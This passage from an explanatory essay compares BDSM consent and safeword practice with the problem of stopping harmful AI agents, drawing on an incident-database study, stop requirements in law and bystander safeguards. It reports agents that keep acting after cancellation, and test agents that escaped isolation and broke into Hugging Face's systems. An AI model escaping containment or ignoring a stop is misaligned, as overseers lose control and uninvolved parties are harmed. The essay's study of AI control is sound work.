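A person who distrusts the club can go to the police, but only 29 people in the 2014 survey did so, and two of those reports led to convictions. Nearly half of those who didn't go to the police thought the violation wasn't serious enough to report. Another 12% distrusted the police or expected not to be believed.

American criminal law hardly recognises the agreement behind a BDSM scene. The Model Penal Code, on which many states have based their laws, allows consent as a defence to some bodily harm but not to serious harm. Galilee-Belfer found that, outside sport, courts are reluctant to allow even this limited defence. In *People v. Jovanovic*, a New York appeals court held that consent is no defence to an assault that causes injury or risks serious harm, even if the victim asked for it. Courts in other states have reasoned that an assault breaches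 the public peace, so the victim alone can't excuse it.

This can work against both partners. A top may face prosecution for something the bottom wanted, and the bottom can't have the case withdrawn under the "no-drop" policies that some prosecutors use for domestic violence. A bottom whose safeword the top ignored has to explain the violation to officials who may regard the whole scene as an assault. Galilee-Belfer would like courts to treat consent in BDSM more as they do in sport. A revised section of the Model Penal Code on sexual assault allows explicit prior permission for some force or restraint. According to Moxie and colleagues, this doesn't extend to pressure on the neck.

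Users can usually consent to losing their own property, so this law has no close counterpart for an inbox agent. But the idea that one person's agreement can't settle a matter of public concern applies well to agents whose mistakes affect other people.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

AI has no survey like the NCSF's, but in *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used the AI Incident Database to study whether anyone stops AI systems that cause harm. Perez excluded 187 of the 1,400 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80%), no one stopped the system.

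"No stop" means that nothing interrupted the harm while it was happening. It doesn't imply that someone pressed a stop button and it failed, and withdrawing a product afterwards doesn't count as a stop. For example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. Perez counts this as no stop, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days.

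Most of the 241 stops came from institutions:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private body decided to | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff worked in real time | 32 |

None of these neatly describes a user who kills the program by hand, as Yue did.

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had set one up. Perez calls what was missing a legal gap if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use or require them, and a technical gap if somebody would first have had to build the means. Overall, 80% of the gaps were legal, but most were technical for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps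 with little supervision.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Share with a stop | Legal gaps | Technical gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

The last row is the relevant one here, and it fits the evidence that cancelled agents often keep acting. But it provides little evidence about software, because only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and one involved another system. Perez doesn't know why stops were more common for agentic systems. People may be warier of them, or the systems may be more dangerous.

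### How far to trust the coding

Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident independently using written instructions that Perez had fixed in advance. They agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of cases, and on whether a stop would have been feasible in about 60%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.46 and 0.32. (Kappa tends to come out low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here.)

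Perez settled most disagreements by preset rules and personally decided those that involved agentic systems or physical harm. Perez had already looked at the disagreements in 200 incidents when finalizing the rules, but deposited them under embargo before applying them to the whole set. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five, so two models from rival companies can make the same mistake.

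The split between legal and technical gaps is less reliable than the overall rate of stops, because it has no measure of agreement and because deepfakes and similar content were classed as legal gaps under the instructions. A reader who thinks platforms can't reliably detect deepfakes would class many of those cases as technical gaps.

Perez's data also don't include the total number of attempts to stop an agent. The database collects reported harms, and an agent that somebody stops in time rarely makes the news, so the 80% can't be the chance that a stop fails. Munirathinam's halt trials do include that total, but they used simple tasks and a handful of models. A company that runs millions of agent sessions could count how often its users press stop and how many actions follow, which would be more useful to a designer than any of these figures.

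### What the law requires

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and most of those concern a service or its use. Three target the system while it runs: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national ones. It requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and it lets the authorities order a suspension.

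Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets human overseers interrupt the system. The system must then stop "in a safe state", which the Act doesn't define. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must suspend it when there is reason to think it presents a risk. Public authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market, but the Act doesn't give them the power to operate the stop button themselves.

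The stop requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them along with other obligations for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit were due to comply from 2 August 2026 and now have until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products. These rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that tidies a private inbox.

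No US law gives anyone the power to halt a running AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI policies that Perez read provide for delaying the development or release of a model, but not for halting one already in use.

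### Who could play the part of the community

A club has monitors, a complaints procedure and the power to expel. For agents, similar functions are spread across companies and public bodies. The pairings below are analogies, but most of the weak points come from the evidence above.

| In a BDSM community | Nearest counterpart for agents | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Event monitor | A separate program or person who can halt the run | The company that sells the agent often supplies both |
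| References | Public records of incidents | They list failures but not successful runs |
| Organisers who hear complaints | The developer's or deployer's own staff | They investigate their own product |
| Expulsion | A model provider or cloud service cuts the agent off | The program may start again elsewhere |
| Police and courts | Regulators and courts | Few can order a stop while the agent is running |

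No single body could do all of this, because different firms usually control the different parts of the system. Perez lists six places where somebody could halt an agent: the model, the connections to the agent's tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Stopping one part can leave another running, and no instrument that Perez examined requires anyone to coordinate a stop across several of them.

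Companies that judge their own products have a conflict of interest, but even regulators may have to take a company's word. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures, the proof of deletion was a sworn statement from Everalbum. Outside auditors would help. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several large developers signed in September 2026, recommends hiring them, but it is voluntary and doesn't mention halting a system.

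Insurers could also put pressure on companies. An insurer might charge less for an agent with a tested stop control, or refuse to cover one that can delete backups. To set a fair price, it would need to know how many runs there are and how many go wrong, so it would have good reason to demand the figures that researchers lack. This is speculation, and an insurer would care only about losses that somebody can claim for.

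### People who never agreed

An onlooker who dislikes a scene can leave the room, and at least one club tells its members to do so. People affected by an agent often can't avoid it, and may not know it is involved.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and got out onto the internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to any test, had no way to tell the agents to stop, and didn't know whose they were. Its security team, helped by its own agents, detected the intrusion and shut it out. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its test. A small business or an individual in the same position would probably not have had a security team.

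One answer is to give bystanders a stop control. An escalator has a button that anyone may press, because the danger is easy to see and stopping is usually safe. But bystanders may not press it. Perez describes a man who got caught at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Anyone could also misuse a public control by halting a stranger's agent out of malice or to gain an advantage.

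A narrower safeguard, based on the social safeword, would let people withdraw only their own part. Each message could identify its sender as an agent and include a link that stops the agent from contacting the recipient again. Once the recipient used the link, the harness would block that address immediately, whatever the user wanted, while the rest of the job continued. Nobody appears to have tested this. It also wouldn't help people whom the agent affects without contacting them, such as a job applicant whose email it deletes.

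American law already gives outsiders a similar power for one kind of harm. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a person who appears in an intimate image published without their consent can demand its removal without going to court. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Although 48 hours is fast for a legal remedy, an agent that sent one message a minute would send 2,880 in that time.
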